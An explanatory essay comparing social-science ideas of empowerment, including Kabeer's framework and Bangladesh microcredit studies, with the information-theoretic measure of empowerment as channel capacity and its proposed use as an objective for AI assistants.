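# Empowerment in development studies, psychology and information theory

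## What "empowerment" means in development, psychology and information theory

In the social sciences, empowerment is the process by which people with little control over their lives gain more of it, or the resulting condition. Social workers, development economists and community psychologists (who study people in their neighborhoods and organizations as well as individually) have written about it under that name since the 1970s. In 2005 three computer scientists gave the word a second, mathematical meaning. They defined empowerment as the amount of influence an agent's actions can have on what the agent later perceives. The agent can be a person, a bacterium or a robot.

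Suppose a woman in a poor village takes out a small loan to buy a cow. To judge whether the loan empowered her, a development economist would ask whether she now makes decisions that others used to make for her. A community psychologist would ask whether she believes she can change her circumstances, understands what stands in her way, and acts on it, preferably with others. An information theorist would ask how many different outcomes she can now reliably bring about and tell apart.

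The answers can differ. If her husband takes the money, she may have gained nothing by the economist's test but something by the psychologist's, because the weekly meetings with other borrowers gave her allies and some confidence. If she keeps the money but has never thought of trading at the market as something a woman may do, the information theorist still counts the market among her options.

### History of the word

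*Empowering the People*, a history of the term in British social work, traces the verb "empower" to at least the mid-17th century, when it meant to invest someone with legal authority. In *Feminism and the Politics of Empowerment in International Development*, Biewener and Bacqué (2015) date the noun to the mid-19th century and identify two uses of it. In the older use, a higher authority such as a state or a church gives someone power, while in the use that spread from the 1970s, people develop power themselves. Both uses continue, and some of the later disagreements over whether anyone can empower anyone else probably come from switching between them.

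The newer use grew out of the movements of the 1960s, when crowds called for "Black Power!" and "Power to the People!" (Balcazar, Keys and Vryhof, *Empowerment*). Barbara Solomon, an American scholar of social work, brought the idea into her field in *Black Empowerment* (1976). She meant a process that helps lifelong members of a stigmatized group build skills in influencing others and performing valued social roles. Perkins (2010), in *Empowerment*, dates the current sense of the word to Solomon's book. A year after it appeared, Peter Berger and Richard Neuhaus published *To Empower People* with the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. They wanted churches, neighborhood groups and other voluntary associations to take over work from large government agencies. Black social work and the American right were therefore both using the word almost from the start, and Perkins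 thinks it has been ambiguous ever since.

Julian Rappaport, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed the idea of empowerment to community psychologists in 1981. According to Perkins, he objected that professionals who ran prevention programs saw people in distress as bundles of needs, almost as children. He wanted those people to design and control their own help as far as they could. In *Terms of Empowerment/Exemplars of Prevention*, Rappaport (1987) withdrew his earlier suggestion that empowerment and prevention were incompatible. He now held that prevention was a family of methods, while empowerment was what the field should try to explain. He also wanted the word to cover both a sense of personal control and actual influence, including political power and legal rights. Psychologists have found the sense of control much easier to study. Perkins complains that far too many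 of them have asked how to make people feel empowered, and too few have asked how people gain the power to improve their conditions.

Feminists in poor countries came to the term differently. The Brazilian educator Paulo Freire had taught poor adults to read by having them discuss their living conditions, which they came to see as made by people and open to change. Batliwala, an Indian activist and researcher, describes in *Putting power back into empowerment* how feminists drew on his approach although he had ignored the subordination of women. She places the concept in the 1980s, but Biewener and Bacqué find South Asian feminists using the term from the mid-1970s. These activists disliked government programs that treated women as beneficiaries to whom officials handed out welfare and money. They wanted women to see themselves as people with rights and then to organize with others, and they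 did not consider a loan enough by itself.

In 1985 DAWN, a new network of women researchers and activists from what was then called the Third World, circulated a platform at the NGO forum held alongside the UN World Conference on Women in Nairobi. *Women's Empowerment* (Esplen, Heerah and Hunter, 2006) summarizes the argument of the resulting book by Gita Sen and Caren Grown. The book argued that aid was shrinking and that women were losing access to resources while households and whole countries survived on their work. Any solution therefore had to include the empowerment of women, and collective action was a fundamental part of that.

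International agencies adopted the term within a decade. Batliwala recounts how aid donors replaced their earlier phrases, "people's participation" and "women's development", with "empowerment", and how governments picked up the word through the 1995 women's conference in Beijing. By 2000 the World Bank had made empowerment one of its three pillars of poverty reduction. Calvès (2009), in *« Empowerment »*, also traces the term from radical activists to international agencies and describes the last stage as cooptation.

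Academic use grew just as quickly. In *Empowerment Theory, Research, and Application*, Perkins and Zimmerman (1995) searched a psychology database for titles and abstracts containing the root "empower". They found 96 articles for the thirteen years to 1986 and 686 for the next seven. They warned that without more precision the concept would stay "warm and fuzzy". Use grew more slowly in Britain, where the *British Journal of Social Work* printed only two original articles that mentioned the word before 1990.

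### The formal measure

Engineers who build adaptive systems usually write a separate goal for each system and task. In *Empowerment* (2005), the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted one goal that would suit any animal or machine. They saw that sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person all give their owner more options. Players of the board game Othello had similarly learned that the player with more available moves is usually better off.

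Klyubin and colleagues proposed counting the outcomes that an agent can reliably bring about and tell apart, rather than its moves, because two moves can have the same result and one move can have several. They express the measure in bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of outcomes. (The technical name is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its later perceptions.) If everything the borrower does leads to the same place, her score is zero, however many things she is free to do. Unreliable actions add less than reliable ones. The measure also includes only effects that the agent can perceive. A neurosurgeon might see that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire, but if you never notice any effect, that ability adds nothing to your score. Many later papers remove this restriction by replacing the agent's perceptions with states of the world. The name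 "information-theoretic empowerment" distinguishes this quantity from other meanings of "empowerment".

The measure doesn't depend on which outcomes are worth having. Klyubin and colleagues make this point with the example of an animal that lives in total darkness and can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. The flash raises the animal's empowerment whether or not it is useful. A 2006 World Bank study, discussed by Biewener and Bacqué, defines empowerment as a process of enhancing people's capacity to make purposive choices and to turn them into "desired actions and outcomes". This is probably the closest the development literature comes to the formal idea, since both link a choice to its result, but the formal version has no counterpart to "purposive" or "desired".

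### Process and state, person and group

"Empowerment" can mean becoming more powerful or being so. Perkins and Zimmerman separate empowering processes from empowered outcomes, and they do this for individuals, organizations and communities alike:

| Level | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Taking part in community organizations | A sense of control in particular situations; skill in mobilizing resources |
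| Organization | Collective decisions, shared leadership | Growth, networks with other organizations, leverage over policy |
| Community | Collective action to gain access to resources | Pluralism, coalitions, resources that people can reach |

Information-theoretic empowerment is a state. One can measure it before and after a woman receives a loan, and the difference is a number of bits. She could gain the same number through her own campaign or from a gift, and a rich neighbor could gain it by buying his twentieth cow. Social definitions usually exclude the rich neighbor because they require people to start from some disadvantage. Solomon's definition begins with stigma. Perkins and Zimmerman quote one from a group at Cornell University that begins with people who lack an equal share of valued resources. The economist Naila Kabeer, whose framework of resources, agency and achievements many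 development researchers use, begins with people whom others have denied the power to make strategic life choices, such as whom to marry. Esplen and colleagues note that Kabeer treats empowerment as both a process and an end result.

The process of empowerment can also conflict with the state of being empowered. Perkins and Zimmerman describe a teenager who confronts the local gang to gain some control over his neighborhood. A theorist of empowering processes would hope for this kind of action, but it may well leave him with fewer options than he had before.

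Empowerment can also be present at one level and lacking at another. In a study introduced by Perkins and Zimmerman, the psychologist Kroeker spent seven months observing an agricultural cooperative in Nicaragua. The cooperative met its members' immediate needs and gave them a broad share in decisions, but local service providers outside it often thought it badly organized, and national politics in 1989 worked against it. But effects can pass from a group to its members. Perkins describes long-running research by Susan Saegert on low-income residents, mostly minority women, who ran housing cooperatives in some of New York's hardest neighborhoods. Leading the cooperatives improved the women's well-being, the condition of their buildings and their political engagement, including voting.

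Perkins concludes from such work that a person's mastery over fears or habits is valuable but is not empowerment, which he considers collective by definition. Psychologists, he argues, already have names for this mastery, including self-efficacy. On that view, a measure defined for one agent has the wrong subject. This seems too strict, given that his own table includes a row for individuals and Rappaport applies the term to individual citizens. Rappaport makes the subtler point that understanding what the word means in a given case requires knowing what, or whom, the person has authority over. The model of Klyubin and colleagues uses a single variable for everything apart from the agent's actions and perceptions, so a borrower's husband, her lender and the weather would all be grouped together.

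### Power to, over, with and within

Jo Rowlands, a British writer on development, argued in *Empowerment examined* that people with different ideas of power will mean different things by empowerment. Her 1997 book set out the kinds of power that development writers now commonly distinguish. *Power over* is the ability to make others comply. *Power to* is the ability to do or create. *Power with* is what people can achieve together but not alone. *Power within* is a person's sense of worth and of being entitled to act. Biewener and Bacqué place *power within* and an individual's *power to* at the psychological level, and *power with* and *power over* at the level of relationships and organizations. They add a political level, at which collective action changes institutions.

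Information-theoretic empowerment mostly measures "power to", but it also counts "power over" without distinguishing the two. If the borrower can order her daughter-in-law to milk the cow, the borrower's score rises because the daughter-in-law's obedience is one more outcome she can bring about. Some power comes at another person's expense in this way, but not all power does. *Empowering the People* cites the social work writer Thompson, who holds that a professional can use power to generate more power for a client.

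"Power with" is harder to measure this way. Suppose forty borrowers can together force a moneylender to lower his rates. If any one of them could stay at home without changing the result, her own actions make almost no difference to it, and her individual score barely changes. A score for the whole group would change, but someone would first have to decide to treat the forty as a single agent. "Power within", such as a woman's sense that she is entitled to act, need not affect the score at all, because the measure covers only what a person's actions could do.

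### Why the comparison matters

This matters because information-theoretic empowerment is no longer just a tool for simulated animals. AI researchers now propose that an assistant should maximize it, or something related, for the person it helps. The objective is attractive because it is goal-agnostic, meaning the assistant need not know or infer what the person wants. It is often hard to tell what people want, and an assistant that acts on a wrong guess may do a lot of harm, so leaving people with more options seems safer.

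How safe this is depends on what the number includes. An assistant that maximizes it for someone could give that person what Solomon and Batliwala hoped for, or something much more limited that is also called empowerment. Real cases can settle much of this, because researchers have recorded what happened to borrowers, students, nursing-home residents and parents whom someone set out to empower. For each case, we can ask what the formal measure would have captured and what it would have missed. If it repeatedly misses the same things, we can also ask whether anyone can add them to the objective while keeping what made it attractive, which is that the assistant does not have to know what people want.

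## A simulated agent in a grid: empowerment as channel capacity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, of the University of Hertfordshire, started from the problem that natural selection can't prepare a species separately for every situation it may meet, because a single wrong move can kill an animal and populations are often small. They guessed that animals might have a general way of telling good situations from bad ones before the consequences arrive, relying only on what they can do and perceive nearby. They thought this sense might plausibly track the number of options available, which sugar, rank and money all increase.

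Counting an agent's options by what it perceives can distinguish actions that an onlooker might treat as the same. For example, turning a page with either hand leaves the same page open, but you feel a different hand move in each case.

### Mutual information and capacity

Let A be the agent's action and S what it perceives afterwards. The entropy of S is the uncertainty about S in bits:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

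A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2, and a certain outcome has 0. H(S | A) is the average uncertainty about S that remains once you know the action. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Suppose an agent has four actions, each of which always leads to a different state, and uses them equally often. The entropy of the resulting state, H(S), is 2 bits. Knowing the action removes all of this uncertainty, so the mutual information between action and state is also 2 bits.

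Suppose a lamp has a two-way switch that does the wrong thing 10% of the time. If the agent uses both positions equally, the lamp is on half the time and H(S) is 1 bit. Knowing the switch's position leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty (−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1), so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. One error in ten removes almost half the control because nobody can tell which attempts will fail. An error rate of 50% leaves no control, but at 100% the score returns to 1 bit, since a switch that always does the opposite of its label is perfectly reliable. The score does not depend on whether the person using the switch knows that it is reversed.

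Mutual information also depends on how often the agent takes each action. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any distribution of actions can produce:

C = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Using every action equally often is best in both examples, so 2 and 0.53 bits are also the capacities. Elsewhere it can be a poor choice. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with a hundred actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last to another. Using them equally often gives only about 0.08 bits. The capacity is 1 bit, reached by taking the last action half the time.

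### The perception-action loop

Ordinarily, an agent's sensor registers something about the world and the agent acts in response. The action changes the world, which affects the next sensor reading. Klyubin and colleagues call this the perception-action loop.

Because of the loop, one can't measure an agent's control by observing it and computing the mutual information between what it does and what happens. Suppose it rains on half of all days and a farmer carries an umbrella on exactly those days. Whether she has her umbrella gives 1 bit of information about the weather, but she has no control over it.

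The remedy is to cut the link from sensor to action, so that the actions vary independently of everything else. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compares this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. Any correlation between the actions and the sensor readings must then be caused by the actions, so the umbrella example scores zero.

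For an agent that starts in state r and takes n actions in a row, n-step empowerment is

𝔈ₙ(r) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S | r)

where S is the sensor reading just after the last action. In the original version the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance and can't adjust it along the way. The formula does not predict what the agent will do. The maximizing distribution serves only to score the state. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment: An Introduction*, explain, even an agent that seeks high empowerment would not normally act according to that distribution. It would calculate how it could affect the world without actually doing all those things.

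### Counting cells

The group's other paper of 2005, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, placed an agent on an infinite grid. At each step the agent can stay put or move to one of the four neighboring cells, and its sensor reports its position. The world is deterministic, so H(S | A) is zero and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach. In n steps on open ground it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. After four steps that is 41 cells, even though there are 5⁴ = 625 possible action sequences.

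Walls reduce the count. In a corner, two of the four moves run into a wall and have the same result as staying put. The same counting gives these values:

| Where the agent starts | One step | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 41 cells, 5.36 bits |
| Against a long straight wall | 4 cells, 2.00 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits |
| In a corner | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 15 cells, 3.91 bits |
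| At the closed end of a narrow corridor | 2 cells, 1.00 bit | 5 cells, 2.32 bits |

Klyubin and colleagues also calculated empowerment for every cell of a walled 10 × 10 maze. Over ten steps it ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, and it tended to be highest in the cells with the shortest average distance to the rest of the maze. They suggested that the calculation could account for a predator without a special rule about danger, because once the predator has eaten the agent, every action has the same effect and empowerment falls to zero.

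Many later papers count something different. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) includes the whole path and lets the agent respond to what happens on the way. On open ground each of the 625 sequences traces a different path, so counting paths would raise the four-step score from 5.36 to 9.29 bits. Scores from different papers are therefore often not comparable, even when they are all called empowerment and measured in bits.

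### The limits of the agent's own sensors

A second experiment on the grid added a box. In five steps, an agent on open ground can reach 61 cells, which gives it an empowerment of 5.93 bits. If it can push the box and its sensor reports where the box is, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, or about 220 combinations of agent and box positions. If the box can't be moved, empowerment falls slightly, to 5.86 bits at the lowest, because the box is in the way.

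Klyubin and colleagues then changed the sensor so that it no longer detected the box. The scores around the fixed box stayed the same, since the agent still could not pass through it. Around the movable box they fell back to 5.93 bits everywhere. The agent could still push that box, but its sensor no longer registered the change.

By this definition, a citizen whose vote decides an election gains no empowerment from it if she never perceives any effect of the result. If empowerment is measured by her effect on the state of the world instead, her influence counts even if she never learns of it. Neither definition seems clearly right for people, and neither measures whether she believes she has influence, which psychologists study separately.

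The sensor can also cap an agent's empowerment. In another simulation, Klyubin and colleagues let an evolutionary algorithm design the sensor. The agent lived on a grid with a signal source at the center and could stay put or move one cell per step. Its sensor had up to 20 detectors at fixed positions around it and reported only which of them received the strongest signal. The algorithm kept the designs with the highest four-step empowerment after subtracting a small penalty for each detector. At the source, the best sensor reached 4.32 bits. The agent could reach 41 cells in four steps, but a sensor with 20 possible readings can deliver at most log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits. For an agent that started 20 cells from the source along both axes, the best score was 2.81 bits.

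The shape of the best sensor also changed with distance. Up to 11 cells from the source, the detectors formed a cluster, which gave the agent its rough position. From 12 cells outward, they formed an arc, which gave it only the direction of the source. The researchers had not programmed this change, and they thought it hinted at how one general principle might produce different senses in different species.

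An agent's empowerment can also depend on what it knows about its situation. Imagine a lamp whose wiring reverses at random each morning. Someone who knows the day's wiring has 1 bit of control over the light, while someone who doesn't has zero, because either switch position gives light half the time. In 2008 the same researchers tested whether a robot could acquire such knowledge from its own data. A Sony AIBO robot dog tilted its head at random and measured the distance to whatever was in front of it, which was sometimes a book placed there by the experimenters. A search for the two-state memory that most increased the robot's empowerment tended to find one that tracked the book, provided the book made a significant difference to empowerment. Most calculations skip this step, as Salge and colleagues acknowledge, and compute empowerment from the true state of the world. This credits the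 agent with knowledge it may not have.

### Effective empowerment

Researchers who want an assistant to maximize a person's empowerment can't try out everything the person might do, but they have records of what people did. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) therefore drops the maximum used in channel capacity. It uses the mutual information between a person's action and a later state, given how the person and the assistant currently behave, and calls this effective empowerment. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer states more likely. The objective sums these values over time, giving later ones less weight.

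Consider a person with four reliable options, and look at a single choice. Her capacity is 2 bits whatever she does. Her effective empowerment depends on her habits:

| How she chooses | Capacity | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Each option equally often | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| One option 70% of the time, the others 10% each | 2 bits | 1.36 bits |
| Always the same option | 2 bits | 0 bits |

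In the last row an observer could have predicted both her action and its result, so learning what she did adds no information. She may be entirely content with her choice, but taking away the other three options would not change her effective empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that once we know a person's goal, her actions generate no information in this sense if she pursues it without any randomness, however much those actions achieve. They regard such pursuit as typical of rational people.

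Effective empowerment depends on whose behavior goes into the calculation, so it can rise above zero when researchers pool people. Suppose four people each always choose the same option, but no two choose the same one. Each person has an effective empowerment of 0 bits, but their pooled choices are spread evenly over four options and give 2 bits.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents the restriction to actual behavior as an advantage, because an assistant will then help people reach the states they want instead of all possible states. This is only partly right. A person may leave an option unused because she dislikes it or because someone would punish her for taking it, and her behavior may look the same in both cases. Capacity at least includes the unused option, though it doesn't distinguish these cases either.

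### Computing the number

Without noise, computing empowerment means counting distinguishable results. With noise, the usual method is an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published in 1972. It starts by giving every action the same probability. For each action, it then calculates, in bits, how far that action's results differ from the average results across all actions. It multiplies the action's probability by 2 raised to that number, rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one, and repeats until the estimate settles.

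In a corner of the grid, an agent that uses its five actions equally often ends up where it began 60% of the time and in each of the two open cells 20% of the time, which gives 1.37 bits. The algorithm multiplies the probabilities of the three actions that leave the agent in place by 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and those of the two that move it by 5. After rescaling, the agent is equally likely to end up in each of the three cells, and the score is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The algorithm needs only one correction here, but it needs more in noisy cases.

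The computation needed to calculate empowerment grows steeply with the number of steps. Five actions over ten steps give almost ten million possible sequences, and Jung and colleagues calculate that the computation grows with the square of the number of sequences. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) handles longer horizons by sampling some of the sequences.

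In a noise-free simulation of a system that varies continuously, such as a moving arm, almost every action would have its own slightly different result, so every state would receive the maximum score. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little noise and estimate the score from random samples. When they don't know how the system responds to actions, they use a statistical method that learns this from experience and estimates its own uncertainty. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the standard calculation as too slow for a robot in operation and proposes a faster approximation.

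Another shortcut is to treat the effects of actions as linear and the noise as Gaussian, which gives the problem a textbook solution. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this, dividing a fixed budget of action strength among the directions in which actions can have an effect. The researcher has to set the budget, the amount of noise, and a "sensor" that selects which parts of the world count. These are mostly technical settings for a robot, but when the agent is a woman with a loan, choosing which parts of her world count is a large part of deciding what empowerment means.

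### Balancing a pole

The 2008 paper also tested whether high empowerment goes with situations that people would call good. The researchers simulated a cart on a track with a pole hinged to its top. At each step a controller could push the cart left or right with a fixed force, and the sensor reported the pole's angle after ten steps. Once the pole leaned too far for any push to affect its final angle, empowerment was zero. A controller that always chose the push leading to higher empowerment kept the pole upright, a classic exercise in control engineering, although it had not been given that task.

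The result is impressive, but the task suits empowerment well. Keeping a pole upright means avoiding states that can't be escaped, and Jung and colleagues say that their method works for a class of problems in which the aim is to keep a system "alive". The choice of horizon also matters. Klyubin and colleagues note that a predator loses short-term empowerment during a hunt because it spends time and energy, but gains long-term empowerment if it catches its prey. A predator that maximized empowerment over only a few steps would therefore avoid hunting. Salge and colleagues say that the research does not yet provide a conclusive argument that animals evolved to behave as if they maximized empowerment.

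Klyubin and colleagues also give a counterexample, in which someone wants the pole to fall to the right and a controller that maximizes empowerment works against that goal. They answer that an upright pole is still the best place to start, because one can let it fall at any time but can't raise it again once it has fallen. This is a good reason to keep options open until one knows what one wants, but it assumes that the agent will later be free to act on its goal. If a separate controller keeps holding the pole upright, the pole never falls, even though the agent's empowerment score stays high.

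## Loans to women in Bangladesh: resources, agency and achievements

Small loans to poor women were common in rural Bangladesh by the early 1990s. A woman could borrow the equivalent of $75 to $100 if she joined a small group of borrowers and made weekly repayments. Supporters of this lending, known as microcredit, hoped that it would empower women, though a wife had little control over a loan if her husband spent it. Researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether microcredit empowered women, and Naila Kabeer's framework helps to explain why.

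### Kabeer's framework

In *Resources, Agency, Achievements*, Kabeer (1999) defines empowerment as the process by which people gain the ability to make strategic life choices after being denied it. Her examples in *Gender equality and women's empowerment* (2005) include where to live, whether and whom to marry, how many children to have, and whether one may move about and associate freely. These choices set the limits within which a person makes everyday ones. Whether a choice is strategic depends on the place. In *Three faces of agency in feminist economics* (2020), Kabeer points out that taking a paid job can be a strategic choice where custom denies it to women, but is much less significant where everyone takes it for granted.

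The ability to choose has three dimensions. *Resources* are the means of choosing, and they include skills, relationships, and claims a person can expect to make in the future, as well as land and money. The terms on which a person holds resources matter as well as the amount. A woman who can use a field only as her husband's dependent can't rely on it if she wants to leave him.

*Agency* is the ability to define one's goals and act on them. Surveys tend to measure agency by who makes the decisions in a household, but Kabeer also includes negotiation, deception and manipulation. Some rural women in South Asia earn money without telling their husbands, or get neighbors to raise animals for them. A survey about household decisions could easily record these women as having no say. *Achievements* are the outcomes of people's choices.

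A change in one dimension can lead to changes in the others, though not automatically. An income may give a woman more say at home, and women who organize may win access to new resources. In a lecture described in *Professor Naila Kabeer* (Rowe, 2019), Kabeer urged evaluators to ask first whether a resource reached the women, and then whether it increased their agency.

An achievement is evidence of empowerment only if it came from a choice, and Kabeer sets conditions for what counts as one. The person must have been able to choose otherwise, which poverty often rules out, and must have seen that she could. Her choice must also not take away other people's ability to make their own strategic choices. Employment statistics don't distinguish a woman who takes a job to become more independent from one who takes it because her family has run out of food, but Kabeer calls the second case a "distress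 sale" of labor.

She also distinguishes between performing an assigned role well and challenging it. In India, child mortality fell as more women learned to read, but this may only mean that mothers became better at the role their society had already assigned them. A smaller gap between the death rates of girls and boys would be stronger evidence of empowerment, since it would suggest that mothers were acting against the belief that daughters are worth less than sons.

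For these reasons, Kabeer holds that one can't interpret an indicator of any single dimension without looking at the other two. She cites a finding that women without schooling in rural Bangladesh took part in an average of 1.1 household decisions, compared with 2.3 for women with secondary education. Education may have given women more power, or educated women may have married men who consulted them more often but still had the last word. To tell the difference, a researcher would need to know which decisions these were, whether the wife ever prevailed when the couple disagreed, and what she gained from it. Kabeer (1999), in *The conditions and consequences of choice*, calls this cross-checking triangulation. Any index built from such answers has the same problem, including the later Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index.

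### Two verdicts on the same programs

The best-known lenders were the Grameen Bank, with about two million borrowers, and the Bangladesh Rural Advancement Committee (BRAC), a development organization with more than half a million women in its rural program. Neither asked for collateral. Borrowers belonged to groups that shared responsibility for each member's weekly payment, and every woman had to keep savings in her own account.

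Hashemi, Schuler and Riley published the most influential favorable study in 1996. Their team observed six villages between 1991 and 1994 and recorded the economic activities and income of 120 households every month for a year. In late 1992 they also surveyed about 1,300 married women under 50. The survey compared Grameen members and BRAC members with two groups of women who qualified for loans but had none, one in Grameen villages and the other in villages that neither program had reached.

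Hashemi and colleagues measured eight aspects of empowerment. They asked whether a woman had economic security, whether she could make small and larger purchases, and whether she had a say in important family decisions. They also recorded how freely she moved around, how much her relatives dominated her, what she knew about politics and the law, and whether she had joined campaigns or protests.

*What are the impacts of rural credit programs on female empowerment?* (Ribeiro, 2022) summarizes research which found that membership of either Grameen or BRAC improved women's position. Most members also kept significant control over their income and assets. Grameen had more effect on several economic measures, while BRAC did more for mobility and political participation, possibly because its training often took women outside their villages.

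The terms of a loan could matter too. Grameen lent money for houses only if the land was in the borrower's name, and some men transferred land to their wives as a result. This clearly illustrates what Kabeer means by the terms on which people hold resources. A woman who owns the land under her house is in a much stronger position than one who has only handled cash.

The study's main weakness is that women chose whether to join. Hashemi and colleagues adjusted for social and demographic differences, but a woman willing to defy gossip by attending a public meeting may already have been bolder than her neighbors. Their observations in the villages make it more plausible that the loans had an effect, but can't show how large it was. *Does Micro-Credit Empower Women?* (2003) used a different survey, from 1998–99, and also reached a favorable conclusion. Women in credit programs took a greater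 role in household decisions and had more access to economic resources, wider social networks and more bargaining power.

In *Who Takes the Credit?*, also published in 1996, Goetz and Sen Gupta asked who controlled the money. They objected that evaluators often relied on women's continued demand for loans and high repayment rates. Neither is good evidence of control, since a husband can spend the loan and give his wife the installments. Goetz and Sen Gupta found that male relatives directly invested a significant proportion of the women's loans. The women remained liable for repayment, whether or not they benefited.

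Goetz and Sen Gupta traced part of the problem to lenders that judged their performance by repayment. Fieldworkers had little reason to find out who was using the money, and Goetz and Sen Gupta thought the pressure to secure repayment might outweigh any concern for women's control. Rahman's *Micro credit initiatives for equitable and sustainable development* was more critical. It argued that debts to the Grameen Bank caused anxiety and tension in households and brought many women under new forms of domination, which the bank's official account of its work left out.

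Kabeer examined this disagreement in *Conflicts over Credit* (2001), using what borrowers in another Bangladeshi loan program told her about their own lives. She concluded that the two sides differed mainly in how they understood power within a household. Critics had looked at how families managed the loans, while supporters had looked at what changed in women's lives afterwards. Both could be right about the same woman, whose husband might put the money into his own trade but listen to her more because he needed the next loan.

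In Kabeer's framework, Goetz and Sen Gupta measured agency over one resource, while Hashemi and colleagues measured a mixture of agency and achievements across the rest of a woman's life. Neither measure is enough. A husband who invests his wife's loan may have taken it from her, or they may have agreed that he would invest it because he can trade at the market and she can't. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing whether she could have refused.

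Even so, the critics were right to care about who used the money. Kabeer cites studies, including Hashemi and colleagues', in which access to credit was associated with a long-term fall in domestic violence and an increase in women's assets. Those effects were stronger when women used the loans to start or expand their own businesses.

### Randomized trials and later evidence

Bolder women may be more likely to join. Randomized trials address this by choosing by lot which people or places get access to loans, so the groups with and without access should be alike in boldness and everything else. In *Six Randomized Evaluations of Microcredit* (2015), Banerjee, Karlan and Zinman summarized trials in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia and Morocco. The average effects were modestly positive but not transformative. Four of the trials measured women's power to make decisions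 at home, and only the Mexican one found an improvement, which was small.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a small loan is usually enough to change a woman's position in her family. They don't settle the argument about Bangladesh, because none of the trials took place there and an average close to zero could result from gains for some women and losses for others. The trials also used the kind of question about household decisions that Kabeer considers hard to interpret by itself. Still, they make it likely that part of the difference Hashemi and colleagues found between members and other women existed before the loans.

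Other resources may empower women more than credit does. Kabeer and colleagues surveyed women in Egypt, Ghana and Bangladesh, as she describes in her 2020 chapter. Formal waged work was more consistently associated with a greater say at home, voting and a sense of control than was self-employment, which is what most microcredit funds. Ownership of land and housing was another important predictor. These findings are correlations, so they have the same weakness as the early loan studies, but they fit the suspicion that a resource matters more when nobody else in the family can easily take it over.

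Small loans can still be worth having. In interviews reported in the same chapter, borrowers in Africa and Asia valued paying off a moneylender, managing better and having to beg less. One woman in India said she was holding bank notes of her own for the first time. Kabeer would count these as real improvements, then ask whether they changed anyone's power over the women.

### Women who accept their own subordination

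Kabeer's requirement that a woman see her alternatives creates the hardest problem in the framework. Some women accept a smaller share of the household's food or money, or put up with violence, because anything else seems impossible. Asking them whether they are content will not reveal that they lack choice.

Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, describes such a case in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She thought the abuse was painful and bad but part of a woman's lot, and she does not seem to have thought it violated her rights. She eventually left and now spends much of her time helping other battered women report their cases to the police.

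Other women defend the restrictions on them. Kabeer (2012), in *Empowerment, Citizenship and Gender Justice*, discusses Menon's research on upper-caste Hindu women in urban Orissa, in eastern India, who stayed inside the family compound and mixed almost entirely with relatives. According to Menon, they valued this seclusion as a sign of their superiority and of their independence from the outside world. She concluded that feminist demands for individual rights meant little to them.

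An observer who says that these women are disempowered overrules what they say about their own lives. The theory also risks becoming impossible to refute, because it can treat a woman's complaints as evidence of oppression and the absence of complaints as evidence that she has internalized it. Kabeer warns that powerful outsiders who understand little about the lives of the people they study may suppress those people's voices. The 2001 version of *Resources, Agency, Achievements* adds that measurement can be disempowering if it imposes the researcher's idea of what counts as an achievement.

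But she doesn't accept Menon's conclusion either. She argues that Menon treats a culture as if everyone in it agreed, and so cannot account for a woman who silently resents the life expected of her. A woman may stay silent because she believes in the arrangement, relies financially on the people she would have to confront, fears harassment and ostracism, or cannot imagine living differently.

Kabeer borrows a test from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who asks whether the people constrained by an arrangement could have refused or renegotiated it. This moves attention from a woman's opinions to her circumstances. If one of Menon's women could go out to work and keep her home, children and safety, an observer would have little reason to discount her preference for seclusion. If she would lose all three, her contentment proves very little, even if it is sincere. The test is less useful for a woman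 who could safely refuse but has never thought of doing so.

People's views after they have seen an alternative are useful evidence in that case. Bangladeshi women who went to work in Malaysian factories found that women in another Muslim country had more freedom, and some began to question the stricter interpretations of Islam they had grown up with. Vasanti's later views are similar evidence. Such evidence is imperfect, because new surroundings and friends also exert pressure, but at least the judgment comes from the women themselves.

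### The loan in bits

Suppose a woman could use her loan to buy a cow, a sewing machine, rice to trade or a share in a rickshaw, and each use reliably leads to a different result. If she decides, her information-theoretic empowerment with respect to the loan is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If her husband buys the rickshaw share whatever she does, it is 0 bits. The measure therefore reflects the loss of control that Goetz and Sen Gupta found, without anyone having to ask the woman whether she minds.

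The measure also applies to partial control. Suppose her husband overrides her at random half the time, always putting the money into the rickshaw. Her capacity is then 0.81 bits, less than half of the original 2, because when the money goes into the rickshaw, her choice can't be inferred from the result.

Now suppose she decides, but her husband beats her if she chooses anything except the rickshaw. All four results are still within her reach, so the score is 2 bits. The rest of the comparison is simple counting:

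| Situation | Capacity |
|---|---|
| She chooses among four uses of the loan | 2 bits |
| Her husband overrides her half the time | 0.81 bits |
| Her husband decides regardless | 0 bits |
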